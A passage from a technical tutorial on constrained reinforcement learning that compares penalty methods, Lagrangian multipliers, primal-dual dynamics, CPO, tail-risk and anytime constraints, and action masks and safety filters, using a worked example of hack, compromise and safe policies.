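| logarithmic barrier | β = 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

An exact penalty depends on J_c, the average cost over all of a policy's episodes. It can therefore make a mixture of policies the only optimum, which a reward for single steps or episodes cannot do.

Charging each episode for its own excess gives a different result. Under the even mixture, half the episodes cost 0.5 and exceed the limit by 0.25, so the average charge is 0.125ρ instead of zero. With ρ = 1, the mixture then scores 0.625, less than the 0.65 that compromise scores. Once ρ exceeds 1.2, safe wins. (An excess penalty on each response of a chatbot works in this second way.)

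An algorithm that uses the exact penalty therefore has to estimate the average cost of its current policy. It updates the policy using the reward alone if the estimate is within the limit, and using the reward minus ρ times the cost if the estimate is over it. So the weight on cost switches between 0 and ρ, even though ρ itself is fixed.

### Penalties that depend on past cost

An ordinary reward also can't depend on whether the agent has used up its allowance unless the state records this. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost incurred so far to the state. An episode loses αD if its total cost D exceeds the limit, and otherwise keeps its full reward. The agent receives the penalty for all its past cost at the step where it crosses the limit, and the penalty for any further cost as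 it arises. Jiang and colleagues divide each penalty by γ^t so that discounting doesn't reduce the penalty for late violations.

They derive a finite coefficient that guarantees the average cost stays within the limit. Its numerator is the best return without any limit minus the best return when every episode has to stay within the limit. Its denominator is the limit minus the largest average cost that episodes within the limit can contribute. In the three-policy example, the coefficient is (1 − 0.6)/(0.25 − 0) = 1.6, the same as before. The agent's choice is also the same. Every hack or compromise episode has a cost above 0.25 and incurs the full penalty, so the agent chooses safe once α exceeds 0.6.

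The method does better when some episodes have a moderate cost. Suppose a fourth policy earns 0.7 and has a cost of 0.2 in every episode. Under an ordinary penalty with α = 1.6, it scores 0.38, so the agent chooses safe instead. Under Jiang and colleagues' penalty, it incurs no penalty, and the agent chooses it for any α above 0.4. Its return of 0.7 is still less than the 0.75 from mixing compromise and safe, because that mixture includes individual episodes that exceed the limit.

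The published version, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024), states that increasing the penalty always guarantees a feasible policy, and that standard methods with adjustable multipliers lack this guarantee. The contrast is too strong if it refers to the weight itself, because raising the weight on an ordinary penalty also guarantees feasibility when some policy's cost is strictly below the budget. The advantage of the paper's method is that a high weight does not penalise episodes that stay within the limit, so the agent doesn't have to give up useful behaviour that the designer allows.

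Jiang and colleagues' guarantee also has a stricter requirement, that some policy keeps every episode within the limit. Suppose bad luck causes a cost of 1 in a tenth of episodes, whatever the agent does. An average of 0.1 is well within a budget of 0.25, but no policy keeps every episode below 0.25, so the formula for the coefficient no longer applies. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which uses growing penalties on accumulated cost to train language models to reason, faces the same issue. It proves that violations have zero probability in the limit of an infinite penalty, provided that some feasible policy has a finite return. It suggests setting the budget from the costs of correct answers that an existing model has produced, so that it can be met.

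Penalties of this kind can also enforce other limits with a finite coefficient. Jiang and colleagues' formula gives 0.4/(0.1 × 0.25) = 16 as a sufficient coefficient to ensure that at most a tenth of episodes exceed 0.25. If the penalty applies only to the excess in each episode, the highest-scoring policy is optimal for some limit on the average excess. But the coefficient determines that limit, so a designer who wants a particular limit has to search for the right coefficient, as with an ordinary penalty.

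For this to work, the agent needs a record of its past cost. A delivery robot with a cost limit of 25 may reasonably take a risky short cut if it has used 5, but not if it has used 24, even from the same place. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that for most objectives that are not simple averages, the ordinary state doesn't contain enough information to choose correctly. In a simulated driving task, they compared an agent with a limit on its average cost to one with a limit on its cost above the budget. The first often exceeded the budget in single episodes, sometimes by more than a factor of two. The second, which kept a record of its past cost, exceeded it much less and gave up relatively little reward.

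### What very large penalties do to learning

The guarantees still hold for larger penalties, but they concern the best policy, and a very large penalty can stop the agent from finding that policy.

One reason is noise. Suppose an agent in training still hacks by accident in 1 per cent of episodes. With α = 1.6, the standard deviation of the penalty per episode is about 0.16. With α = 1,000 it is about 100, so an agent trying to detect a difference of 0.4 in reward from total scores alone would have to average about 62,000 episodes to reduce the noise to the size of the difference. Algorithms that estimate reward and cost separately can reduce the problem, but they still multiply any error in the cost estimate by α.

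Even with an exact penalty, the weight is hard to choose. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm improves a policy using data from the previous one, and they show that the worst-case error this introduces grows in proportion to the penalty weight. The weight therefore has to exceed an unknown multiplier, but not by much more than necessary. They suggest either increasing the weight gradually or rescaling the reward and cost estimates so that one fixed weight works across tasks, and they report stable results over a wide range of weights. By contrast, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe penalty methods as needing careful tuning to avoid both persistent violations and excessive caution.

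A large penalty coefficient can make an agent too cautious before it has learned anything useful. Suppose a robot earns 0.6 for walking and nothing for standing still, and a beginner falls in 1 per cent of episodes at a cost of 1. With α = 20, a beginner's walking scores 0.4, so the robot has a reason to keep practising. With α = 1,000, it scores −9.4, and the robot may learn to stand still, even if a skilled walker would never fall and so would score 0.6 with either coefficient. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Jiang and colleagues start with a high coefficient and reduce it by 5 per cent whenever the worst recent episode is within the limit, down to a fixed minimum.

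## Multipliers that respond to violations

In the Lagrangian method, the training algorithm adjusts the weight on cost instead of using a penalty coefficient chosen in advance. This weight is a multiplier, λ, which the algorithm raises while the agent is over the budget and lowers while the agent is under it.

### The update

Each round of the method has two steps. With the current λ, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest score

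J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

It then measures that policy's cost and changes the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

where η is the step size. As with a fixed penalty, the budget has no effect on which policy wins the first step. In the second step it determines whether λ goes up or down.

Here is the method on the three-policy example, with a budget of 0.25, a step size of 0.4 and a starting multiplier of 0.05.

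| Round | λ | Winner | Reward | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | hack | 1 | 1 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.35 | compromise | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | compromise | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.55 | compromise | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 0.65 | safe | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 0.55 | compromise | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 7 | 0.65 | safe | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |

From the fourth round on, the agent alternates between compromise and safe, so it uses each half the time, as the coin toss in the even mixture does on average. Its average reward approaches 0.75 and its average cost 0.25, the same as for the constrained optimum.

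But if the designer stops the run and keeps the latest policy, it will be either the compromise policy, whose cost is twice the budget, or the safe policy, whose cost is zero. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 0.6, but the agent still switches policies whenever λ crosses that value.

The average cost approaches the budget because the multiplier works as a running account. Each round adds η times the excess cost to λ, so after K rounds

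average cost − d ≤ (λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK)

where λ_0 is the starting value and λ_K the latest one. As long as λ stays bounded, the right side shrinks to zero. In the example, λ never exceeds 0.65, so the total excess is never more than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After 100 rounds the average cost is 0.265.

The same formula shows why the method can't guarantee that the agent avoids violations during training. If λ starts too low, it can rise only when the agent exceeds the budget. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises λ* from 0.6 to 6. With the same step size and starting value, the agent then hacks for 7 rounds and chooses compromise for 39 before it first chooses safe. In the original example, it spends 4 rounds over the budget before that point. In both cases the method finds the right level by itself, which a fixed coefficient can't do.

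A multiplier that responds to violations can also correct for a late discovery. Suppose the agent at first knows only hack and safe. The multiplier then cycles through 0.35, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45, and the agent hacks in one round out of four, for an average reward of 0.7. If it discovers compromise when λ is 0.35, it chooses compromise three times in a row, then alternates between safe and compromise. The average cost returns to 0.25 and the average reward rises to 0.75. With a fixed coefficient of 0.5, the same discovery left the agent at a cost of 0.5 permanently.

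The step size η matters too. With η = 4, the first hack raises λ from 0.05 to 3.05, and three safe rounds bring it back to 0.05, so the agent keeps hacking every fourth round. It stays within the budget on average, but earns 0.7 instead of 0.75.

### Why adjusting the multiplier works

λ* is the multiplier that minimises the highest score, which is an upper bound on the constrained optimum's return. In the example, this bound falls by 0.75 per unit of λ where hack scores highest, falls by 0.25 where compromise does, and rises by 0.25 where safe does. Each slope is the budget minus the cost of the highest scorer. The update therefore moves λ downhill on the bound, in steps proportional to the slope. Because the bound is the maximum of several straight lines, it has no local minimum above its lowest value, so going downhill leads towards λ*.

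Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the lowest bound equals the constrained optimum's return if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare. This was not obvious, because a policy's return is neither convex nor concave in its action probabilities. They considered how the best attainable return changes as the designer tightens or loosens the limits, which with one cost is the frontier. Because the frontier is concave, a straight line with slope λ* can touch it at the budget without passing below it anywhere.

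Paternain and colleagues concluded that algorithms of this kind converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. Two years later, the same four researchers, with Calvo-Fullana as first author, wrote that such methods do not in general converge to optimal policies. The later statement is the one to rely on when a designer wants a policy to use after training, because of the ties at λ*.

A duality gap can still appear when the designer doesn't know exactly how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range, and the agent must meet its limit in the worst case. The lowest bound is above the best attainable return, and the gap closes only when the range shrinks to a single value. The earlier argument fails because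 the action probabilities that reproduce a mixture depend on the transition probabilities, so no single set of action probabilities reproduces it across the whole range.

### Keeping the multiplier running

When no single policy is good but the sequence of policies is, a designer can deploy the sequence. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this works for long-run averages, assuming that some policy meets every requirement with a margin, that no step's cost differs from its limit by more than some number B, and that the measured costs are right on average. If the agent always follows a top-scoring policy for the current λ, and λ keeps changing by the rule above, the long-run average cost is within the limit with probability one. The average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible.

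The reward guarantee has a short proof in the simplest case, where each round measures the cost exactly. Write g_k for the excess cost in round k and P* for the constrained optimum's return. The winner's score is at least P*, so

J_r(π_k) ≥ P* + λ_k g_k

The term λ_k g_k can be negative, but not for long. Squaring the update gives

λ_{k+1}² ≤ λ_k² + 2ηλ_k g_k + η²g_k²

Since λ² can't be negative, summing this over many rounds shows that the long-run average of λ_k g_k is at least −ηB²/2. In the three-policy example, B is 0.75, so a step size of η = 0.4 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.75 − 0.1125 = 0.6375, and the actual average is 0.75. With η = 4, the guaranteed limit on the loss is 1.125, which is too large to be useful, although the actual loss is only 0.05.

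To deploy the sequence, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the policy the multiplier λ as an extra input. During training they draw states and multipliers at random and teach one network to maximise the weighted reward for whatever λ it receives. In the example, the network would learn to hack when λ is below 0.2, compromise between 0.2 and 0.6, and play safe above 0.6. Training never uses the budget. After deployment, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, a separate rule updates λ from the measured costs, and the agent continues with the new value. In a larger version of the monitoring problem, all 100 test runs met their requirements.

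The multiplier tracks how far the agent has exceeded its limit, so the agent can alternate without randomising. This suits a company with a total allowance over many episodes, but is much less suitable for a single high-stakes episode. The published algorithm also starts deployment with λ = 0, so the agent begins by maximising reward alone, which in the example means hacking. If λ starts at 0.65 instead, the agent plays safe first, then compromises, and its running average never exceeds 0.25. But choosing that starting value requires some idea of λ*.

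### Which should change faster

In the worked run, the algorithm finds the best policy before each change in λ. Most algorithms instead change both the policy and λ in small steps. They are called primal-dual methods because the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier λ is the dual variable. The usual advice is to change the policy faster than the multiplier.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári objects that changing the multiplier λ slowly "just cannot work". The policy has time to settle on the best response to the current λ, which is typically deterministic. When λ crosses its optimal value λ*, the policy switches to the opposite extreme.

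The post illustrates this with an agent that loses 1 whenever it takes a certain action but has to take it at least half the time, so the best policy takes it exactly half the time. In a simulation without noise, the step sizes in update k were 1/k for the slow variable and 1/√k for the fast one. When the policy was the slow variable and the multiplier λ the fast one, the probability of taking the action settled at one half. With the speeds reversed, λ settled, but the probability kept swinging between its extremes.

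Szepesvári recommends updating the multiplier quickly and the policy slowly, so that the policy responds to a weight that has already adjusted to it. For a fixed policy, the multiplier that lowers the score most is zero if the policy is within the budget and unbounded if it is over. If the designer caps the multiplier at ρ, a very fast multiplier therefore becomes the exact penalty on excess cost, with weight ρ.

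The objection is right about the policy that the designer ends up with, but too strong if applied to slow multipliers in general. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' theorem shows that the sequence of policies can still meet the budget on average. The recommended fix also has weaker support than the objection. Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of it, and he found the oscillations and slow convergence worrying even in the tiny simulation.

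### Making the last policy converge

Average-iterate convergence means that the average of all policies so far approaches the optimum, while last-iterate convergence means that the current policy does. The average is taken over the policies' occupancy measures, not their network parameters.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single training run, the walker switched between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. A designer could easily miss this, because learning looked stable when averaged over several runs.

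Moving the policy gradually does not remove the problem. Suppose the agent mixes only compromise and safe, choosing compromise with probability m. The score is

0.6 + 0.3m − λ(0.5m − 0.25)

An algorithm that follows the slopes changes m at a rate of 0.3 − 0.5λ and λ at a rate of 0.5m − 0.25. Both rates are zero at the equilibrium, m = 0.5 and λ = 0.6. Anywhere else, the pair (m, λ) moves at right angles to the line towards the equilibrium, so it circles around that point. Each straight step lands slightly outside the circle, so the distance from the equilibrium grows, by about 2 per cent per update with a step size of 0.4 for both.

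ReLOAD, the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, corrects this with an optimistic gradient. Each update uses twice the current slope minus the previous one, instead of the current slope alone. This anticipates the next change in slope and bends the path inwards. In the example, the distance now shrinks by about 2 per cent per update, so roughly a hundred updates reduce it to a tenth. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the last policy converges when the algorithm works directly with occupancy measures. They also show that making only the multiplier optimistic is not enough in general, which is a drawback for designers who would rather not change the policy's training algorithm.

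This is consistent with the warning against fixing the coefficient at λ*. ReLOAD's multiplier does approach λ*, but the policy and multiplier converge together, to the one point where their updates leave both unchanged.

Ding and colleagues prove last-iterate results for algorithms that update action probabilities, which is closer to practice. One of their methods adds two small terms to the score: a bonus for randomness, which breaks ties, and a term that steadies the multiplier. If the bonus is 0.01 times the entropy, a measure of randomness, the agent in the example chooses compromise half the time at λ = 0.6 and a fifth of the time at about λ = 0.628. Those mixtures match budgets of 0.25 and 0.1, which share the same λ* without the bonus. In principle, even a fixed coefficient would now select the right mixture, but an error of 0.028 in the coefficient changes the cost by 0.15.

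With this method, the last policy comes within ε of the best reward and exceeds the limit by at most ε. The number of updates this takes grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε requires about 64 times as many. In an optimistic version, the number grows only as the square of log(1/ε), with a constant that depends on the problem. The proof for that version assumes that an episode can start in any state and that all optimal policies spend the same share of time in each state. To remove the remaining violation, Ding and colleagues train against a slightly stricter limit than the real one. For small enough ε, the last policy then meets the real limit, though earlier ones may not.

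### Limiting the predicted cost of each update

A designer who can't accept violations during training might start with a very high multiplier and let it fall. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) argue that this is not adequate in general. Once the multiplier has fallen, the agent may learn a new way to earn reward that requires a higher multiplier, and may learn it faster than the multiplier can rise.

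Their algorithm, usually called CPO, instead predicts the cost of each policy change before making it. At each update, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is at most d and whose action probabilities stay close to the current ones. The policies that are close enough form the trust region. CPO still uses a multiplier internally, but computes it afresh for each update rather than gradually adjusting an old value.

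CPO predicts a new policy's cost by taking the current policy's cost and adding the expected effect of the new action probabilities in the states that the current policy visits. This prediction can be wrong because it leaves out changes in how often the policy visits each state. For example, a robot that becomes slightly more likely to step towards a ledge will also spend more time near it. The error stays small when the new policy is close to the current one.

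Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one.

In one-step episodes γ is effectively zero, so the permitted excess is too. In the three-policy example, CPO could start with a policy that mostly chooses safe, shift probability towards hack and compromise until the cost reaches 0.25, and then replace hack with compromise without exceeding 0.25. If it measured costs exactly, it would approach the even mixture and stay there.

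The bound allows a much larger excess in long episodes. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε, so if ε is 0.01, a policy with a budget of 5 could have a cost of about 19 in the worst case. Actual violations can be far smaller, but the formula doesn't prove that the cost is below 5.

A stricter version of the update accounts for the possible error in the predicted cost. With this version, if the initial policy is within the budget, every later policy is too, and the return never falls. Achiam and colleagues did not use it in practice because its steps are too small when γ is close to 1. The practical algorithm uses linear approximations of the return and the cost, and estimates both from samples, so it sometimes takes a bad step. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit after such a step, the algorithm ignores reward and makes the update that most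 reduces cost. As a safety margin, it can also add to the cost an estimate of how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe state soon.

### Neural networks and delayed corrections

Most of these guarantees concern agents that can follow any policy, but a neural network can follow only the policies its parameters can produce. Paternain and colleagues show that this restriction has little effect if the network can approximate every policy closely. If its action probabilities in each state differ from those of the intended policy by at most ε in total, the shares of time in its occupancy measure differ from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total.

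That error can still matter for a limit. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the shares can differ by 0.1. If the cost per step lies between 0 and 1, the discounted cost can be off by as much as 5, which would equal an entire budget of 5. A richer network reduces the error, but training still has to find the right parameters.

Last-iterate convergence is also harder to guarantee when values are approximated. The guarantee for Ding and colleagues' regularised method with a simple approximation requires estimation errors that shrink as ε⁸, so halving ε requires errors 256 times smaller. Moskovitz and colleagues apply ReLOAD to neural networks but have no convergence proof for that case.

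Networks also take time to relearn. In a small test by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the agent changed its behaviour about 8,000 updates after a primal-dual method's multiplier, λ, crossed the value at which it should have. λ kept rising during the delay, which made the next swing larger. Their network that takes λ as an input avoids this delay because it has already learned what to do at each value.

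The multiplier can also lag behind the policy. CSPO, a 2026 method by Belouadah and colleagues, addresses this by adding a temporary correction to λ whenever the agent is over the budget. The correction grows with the violation and shrinks with the square of the steepness, which is how quickly cost changes as the network's parameters change. If the violation is 0.1 and the steepness is 0.5, the parameters must move about 0.2 to remove it. If the steepness is 5, they need to move only 0.02, and the same correction would overshoot. The correction is zero when the agent is within the budget, so it does not change which policies solve the constrained problem. The theory guarantees only that CSPO approaches a point where the violation is small and minor changes to the network no longer help, which may not be the best policy. The method also relies on accurate estimates of the steepness, which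 can be noisy when costs are rare.

Another source of error is the critic, which learns to predict future rewards and costs. Some algorithms train one critic on the combined penalty, with the multipliers included. *Why Dedicated Critics*, published in 2026, proves that this biases the predictions, because the multipliers change while the critic is learning. Suppose a critic learned the penalty for compromise when λ was 0.35, and λ is now 0.65. It still predicts a penalty of 0.175 instead of 0.325. Compromise then appears to score 0.725 instead of 0.575, which puts it above safe at 0.6, and the agent goes over the budget. Training a separate critic for each cost avoids the bias. That critic learns that compromise has a cost of 0.5, and the algorithm multiplies this by the current λ. When the two approaches were compared in simulated power-system control with several limits, only the separate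 critics met the constraints.

### Costs after training

A designer who has only a few cost estimates can misjudge a policy even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose a mixture chooses compromise 55 per cent of the time and safe otherwise, so its true cost is 0.275. In a test of 100 episodes, its measured cost will be within the budget of 0.25 nearly one time in five. An algorithm that tries many policies and keeps the best one that appears feasible will tend to pick policies whose measured cost was low by chance.

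Costs may also change after training. Suppose compromise costs 0.75 in the real environment instead of 0.5. An even mixture saved after training now has an average cost of 0.375, and nothing in the policy corrects it. An agent that still receives an updated multiplier, with a step size of 0.4, will settle into repeatedly choosing compromise once and then safe twice. This returns its average cost to 0.25 and lowers its average reward to 0.7.

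This works only if someone keeps measuring the cost after deployment and the agent still has a policy with a cost within the budget. If the cost of the safe option rose to 0.3, λ would increase forever and the agent would stay over the budget.

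## What a hard constraint promises

A constraint guarantees only what its formula specifies. In a CMDP, the formula is J_c ≤ d, which limits the average total cost per episode, with later costs counting for less. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint and still behave in ways that many designers would say exceed the limit.

### An average over episodes

The even mixture of compromise and safe has an average cost equal to the budget of 0.25, but half of its episodes have a cost of 0.5, twice the budget. An agent that hacks in a quarter of its episodes and otherwise chooses safe has the same average cost, but each episode in which it hacks has a cost of 1, four times the budget.

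If costs are never negative, limiting the average also limits how common bad episodes can be. At most half of the episodes can cost at least twice the budget, and at most a quarter can cost at least four times the budget, so the two mixtures are the worst cases of their kind. But limiting the average doesn't limit the cost of any single episode. A cost of 250 fits within a budget of 0.25 if it occurs in one episode in a thousand and the rest cost nothing.

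Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. They tested each trained agent for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst. On one navigation task, agents trained with CPO had an average cost of 19, but their worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Across three navigation tasks and five algorithms, the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But most of those agents also exceeded the budget on average, so the figures partly reflect training that failed to meet even the limit on average cost.

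### A total that fades with time

With γ = 0.99, a policy that incurs no cost for 500 steps and then a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted cost of about 0.66. A budget of 5 allows roughly one costly step in twenty if they are evenly spread, but it also allows a policy that incurs no cost for 299 steps and then a cost of 1 at every step after that.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a common way to choose such a budget, which is to divide the acceptable rate of dangerous steps by 1 − γ. A rate of 0.1 with γ = 0.99 becomes a budget of 10. The conversion assumes that dangerous steps are spread evenly. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a policy that is safe for the first 230 steps and dangerous for the other 770 has a discounted cost of about 9.9. It meets the budget even though 77 per cent of its steps are dangerous, well above the acceptable 10 per cent.

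Discounting does no harm if each step really has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, because the discounted cost then equals the expected total cost. Fewer than one episode in a hundred would reach step 500. For an agent that keeps running, the designer can instead limit the expected cost at each step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of constraint, including this one. A policy that starts incurring high costs at step 500 breaks such a limit, but the limit still applies only to the average over episodes.

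### Stricter limits

Let C be the total cost of an episode, without discounting. Four stricter limits are common:

- A chance constraint limits how often episodes exceed the budget: P(C > d) ≤ δ.
- A limit on the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, applies to the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. If q(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes stay at or below, the limit is (1/α) ∫ q(u) du ≤ d, with the integral running from 1 − α to 1. For 100 episodes and α = 0.1, this is the average of the ten most costly.
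- An anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget at every moment, with certainty: P(c_1 + … + c_t ≤ d for every t) = 1.
- A per-step limit requires P(c(s_t, a_t) ≤ ξ) = 1 at every step t. To ban a state or an action, the designer gives it a cost of 1 and sets ξ to 0.

An agent can mix the three policies, for example by choosing safe in 92 of 100 episodes, compromise in 6 and hack in 2. The last column of the table gives the highest return that any mixture can earn under each limit.

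| Limit | This agent | Met? | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| average cost at most 0.25 | 0.05 | yes | 0.75 |
| at most 10% of episodes above 0.25 | 8% | yes | 0.64 |
| worst tenth averages at most 0.25 | 0.5 | no | 0.615 |
| running total never above 0.25 | up to 1 | no | 0.6 |
| no single step above 0.25 | up to 1 | no | 0.6 |

The best policy under the chance constraint hacks in a tenth of the episodes and never chooses compromise, because every violation counts the same, however large. If hack had a cost of 1,000 instead of 1, the agent in the table would still meet the chance constraint, although its average cost would be about 20. The CVaR limit depends on the size of violations, and the best policy under it chooses compromise in 5 per cent of episodes and safe in the rest. Any policy that meets this CVaR limit also meets the first two limits in the table, but it can still have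 a few very bad episodes.

The last two limits give the same result here only because each episode has one step. If the agent spread the same costs evenly over ten steps, no step would cost more than 0.1, but the running total would still exceed 0.25. The timing of costs also matters when some are negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a car, where fuel use is the cost, the tank is the budget and refuelling is a negative cost. A route's net fuel use can be within the budget at the end of the trip even if the car would run out of fuel halfway.

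A limit on an average can sometimes be used to enforce a stricter one. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever entering a forbidden state is at most the expected number of visits to forbidden states. If the designer keeps that number below 0.01, at most 1 per cent of episodes include a visit. This guarantee holds only without discounting. With γ = 0.99, a visit at step 500 has a discounted cost of about 0.0066, so an agent could enter a forbidden state at that step in every episode and stay within a budget of 0.01. With a budget of exactly zero and no negative costs, a limit on the average is as strict as an anytime constraint.

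### Controlling the worst cases

An algorithm can enforce a CVaR limit by raising the multiplier when the average cost of the worst recent episodes exceeds the limit. It can also train a critic to predict a range of possible future costs for each action and penalise the average of the highest predictions.

Tetteh and Fleming tried both methods, and two others, on a navigation task with many hazards. As they tightened the constraints, the return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost of more than about 130, against a budget of 25. The results were much better on simulated running tasks with a speed limit. On one of them, a method called OQ-SAC had no cost in testing and a return of about 2,870. A standard method with an adaptive multiplier had a higher average return, about 3,260, but the cost in its worst tenth of episodes was nearly 600.

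OQ-SAC, which uses a fixed weight on cost, shows that a well-chosen fixed penalty can meet even a limit on the worst episodes. But the right weight varied greatly between tasks. It was 20 to 30 for running, where returns were in the thousands, and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation, where returns were in the tens at most.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control its worst episodes only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. Their results fit this explanation, but at least one method succeeded on every running task and none succeeded on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

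### Accumulated cost as part of the state

Like Jiang and colleagues' penalty, an anytime constraint works best if the agent knows how much cost it has already incurred. Suppose the budget is 1, and the first step costs either 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can stop, which brings no reward and no cost, or go, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If it doesn't know the first step's cost, it must always stop, because going could bring the total to 2. If it does know, it can go whenever that cost was 0, and its average reward is 0.5.

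McMahan and Zhu therefore add the running total to the state. In each state, the agent may take an action only if no possible outcome would push the total over the budget. The result is an MDP without a separate constraint, so standard algorithms can solve it. Some deterministic policy is always optimal, because if a randomising policy never exceeds the budget, each action it might choose must be safe, and the agent can take the best one. This argument fails for a limit on the average, which can require the agent to randomise.

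The larger problem can be hard to solve. Suppose an agent is offered one item at each step and can take it or leave it. Taking an item adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost. Finding the best policy within a weight budget is then the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard.

The difficulty comes from the number of different totals the agent might reach. With 15 items there can be 2^15, or 32,768, totals, and McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute. When they rounded the totals and allowed the agent to exceed the budget by up to 10 per cent, they solved 100-item problems in about two seconds. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives fast approximations for chance constraints and for combinations of different kinds of limit, which also allow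 a small excess.

A designer who can't accept any excess can give the approximate method a slightly smaller budget, but this may sharply reduce the return. If the only valuable item weighs exactly 1, an agent whose budget is cut from 1 to 0.99 can no longer take it and gets nothing. If the limit of 0.99 applied only to the average, the agent could still take the item in 99 per cent of episodes.

Certainty does not cure the effect of discounting either. Wachi and colleagues describe a limit on the discounted total with a remaining budget η, which changes at each step:

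η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t) / γ

The agent keeps to the limit if no step's cost exceeds the current η. With γ = 0.99 and a starting budget of 5, η passes 100 after 299 steps without cost. An η of 100 covers a cost of 1 at every step forever, so from then on the limit has no effect.

### Masks and filters

A designer can enforce a per-step limit by removing the forbidden actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses the term "shield" for a module that blocks or changes unsafe actions before they reach the environment. When the agent chooses from a list of actions, the shield can be an action mask m(s, a), which is 1 for permitted actions and 0 for forbidden ones. A neural network gives each action a score f(s, a), and the agent chooses with probability

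π(a | s) = m(s, a) exp f(s, a) / Σ_{a′} m(s, a′) exp f(s, a′)

A forbidden action has probability zero whatever its score, even if the reward for hack is multiplied by a million. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, the shield can replace an unsafe action with a nearby safe one.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that when a network trained without a mask learns to avoid an action where it is invalid, the action can also become exponentially less likely in unvisited states where it is valid. This happens because the network uses shared features across states. For example, an agent that learns to avoid "open" in rooms where it does nothing may hardly ever try it when it reaches a door.

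A mask that checks only the next step can act too late, after the agent has left the viability kernel and can no longer avoid failure. A safety filter allows an action only if the agent could still avoid failure forever afterwards. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent trained with a perfect filter can do as well as the best policy that never fails. A perfect filter changes only unsafe actions, so every safe policy remains available, and the agent faces an ordinary MDP in which nothing it does can cause a failure. The proof assumes that such a filter exists and that training starts from a state in which failure is avoidable.

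Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car. Before each action, their filter simulated the action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. The car had no violations during training in either of two tasks, and its final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. It reduced violations but did not eliminate them, because the estimates were sometimes wrong.

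Masks and filters are less suitable for limiting an average. If compromise is acceptable in half of the episodes, a fixed mask must either allow it every time, which gives an average cost of 0.5, or forbid it every time, which gives a return of 0.6 instead of 0.75. A mask also doesn't block actions that the designer leaves off the list. In a longer test by Olukola and Rahimi, the mask did not cover the hack, and the trained tutor still chose it about 30 per cent of the time.

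### Filtering after training

A designer can also train an agent without restrictions and add the filter afterwards, but this can greatly reduce the reward. Suppose that no episode may have a cost above 0.5, so only the action hack is forbidden. An agent trained under a mask learns to choose compromise and earns 0.9. An agent trained without a mask learns to choose hack, and if the filter then replaces every hack with safe, it earns 0.6.

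Olukola and Rahimi give a more extreme case, in which the filter falls back on an action that earns nothing. The filtered agent earned about 0.0005, while the agent trained under their constraints earned 0.6. This result depends on the fallback, although they present it as a theorem about filters in general. Their condition on filters would also allow one that substitutes the useful teaching action, and that filter would lose nothing in their example.

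A good fallback may not be enough in longer tasks. Suppose the shortest route to a goal passes through a gate that the filter keeps closed. An agent trained without the filter heads for the gate again each time the filter turns it back, while one trained with the filter learns to take another route. Oh and colleagues mention earlier studies in which such repeated overrides made a system oscillate.

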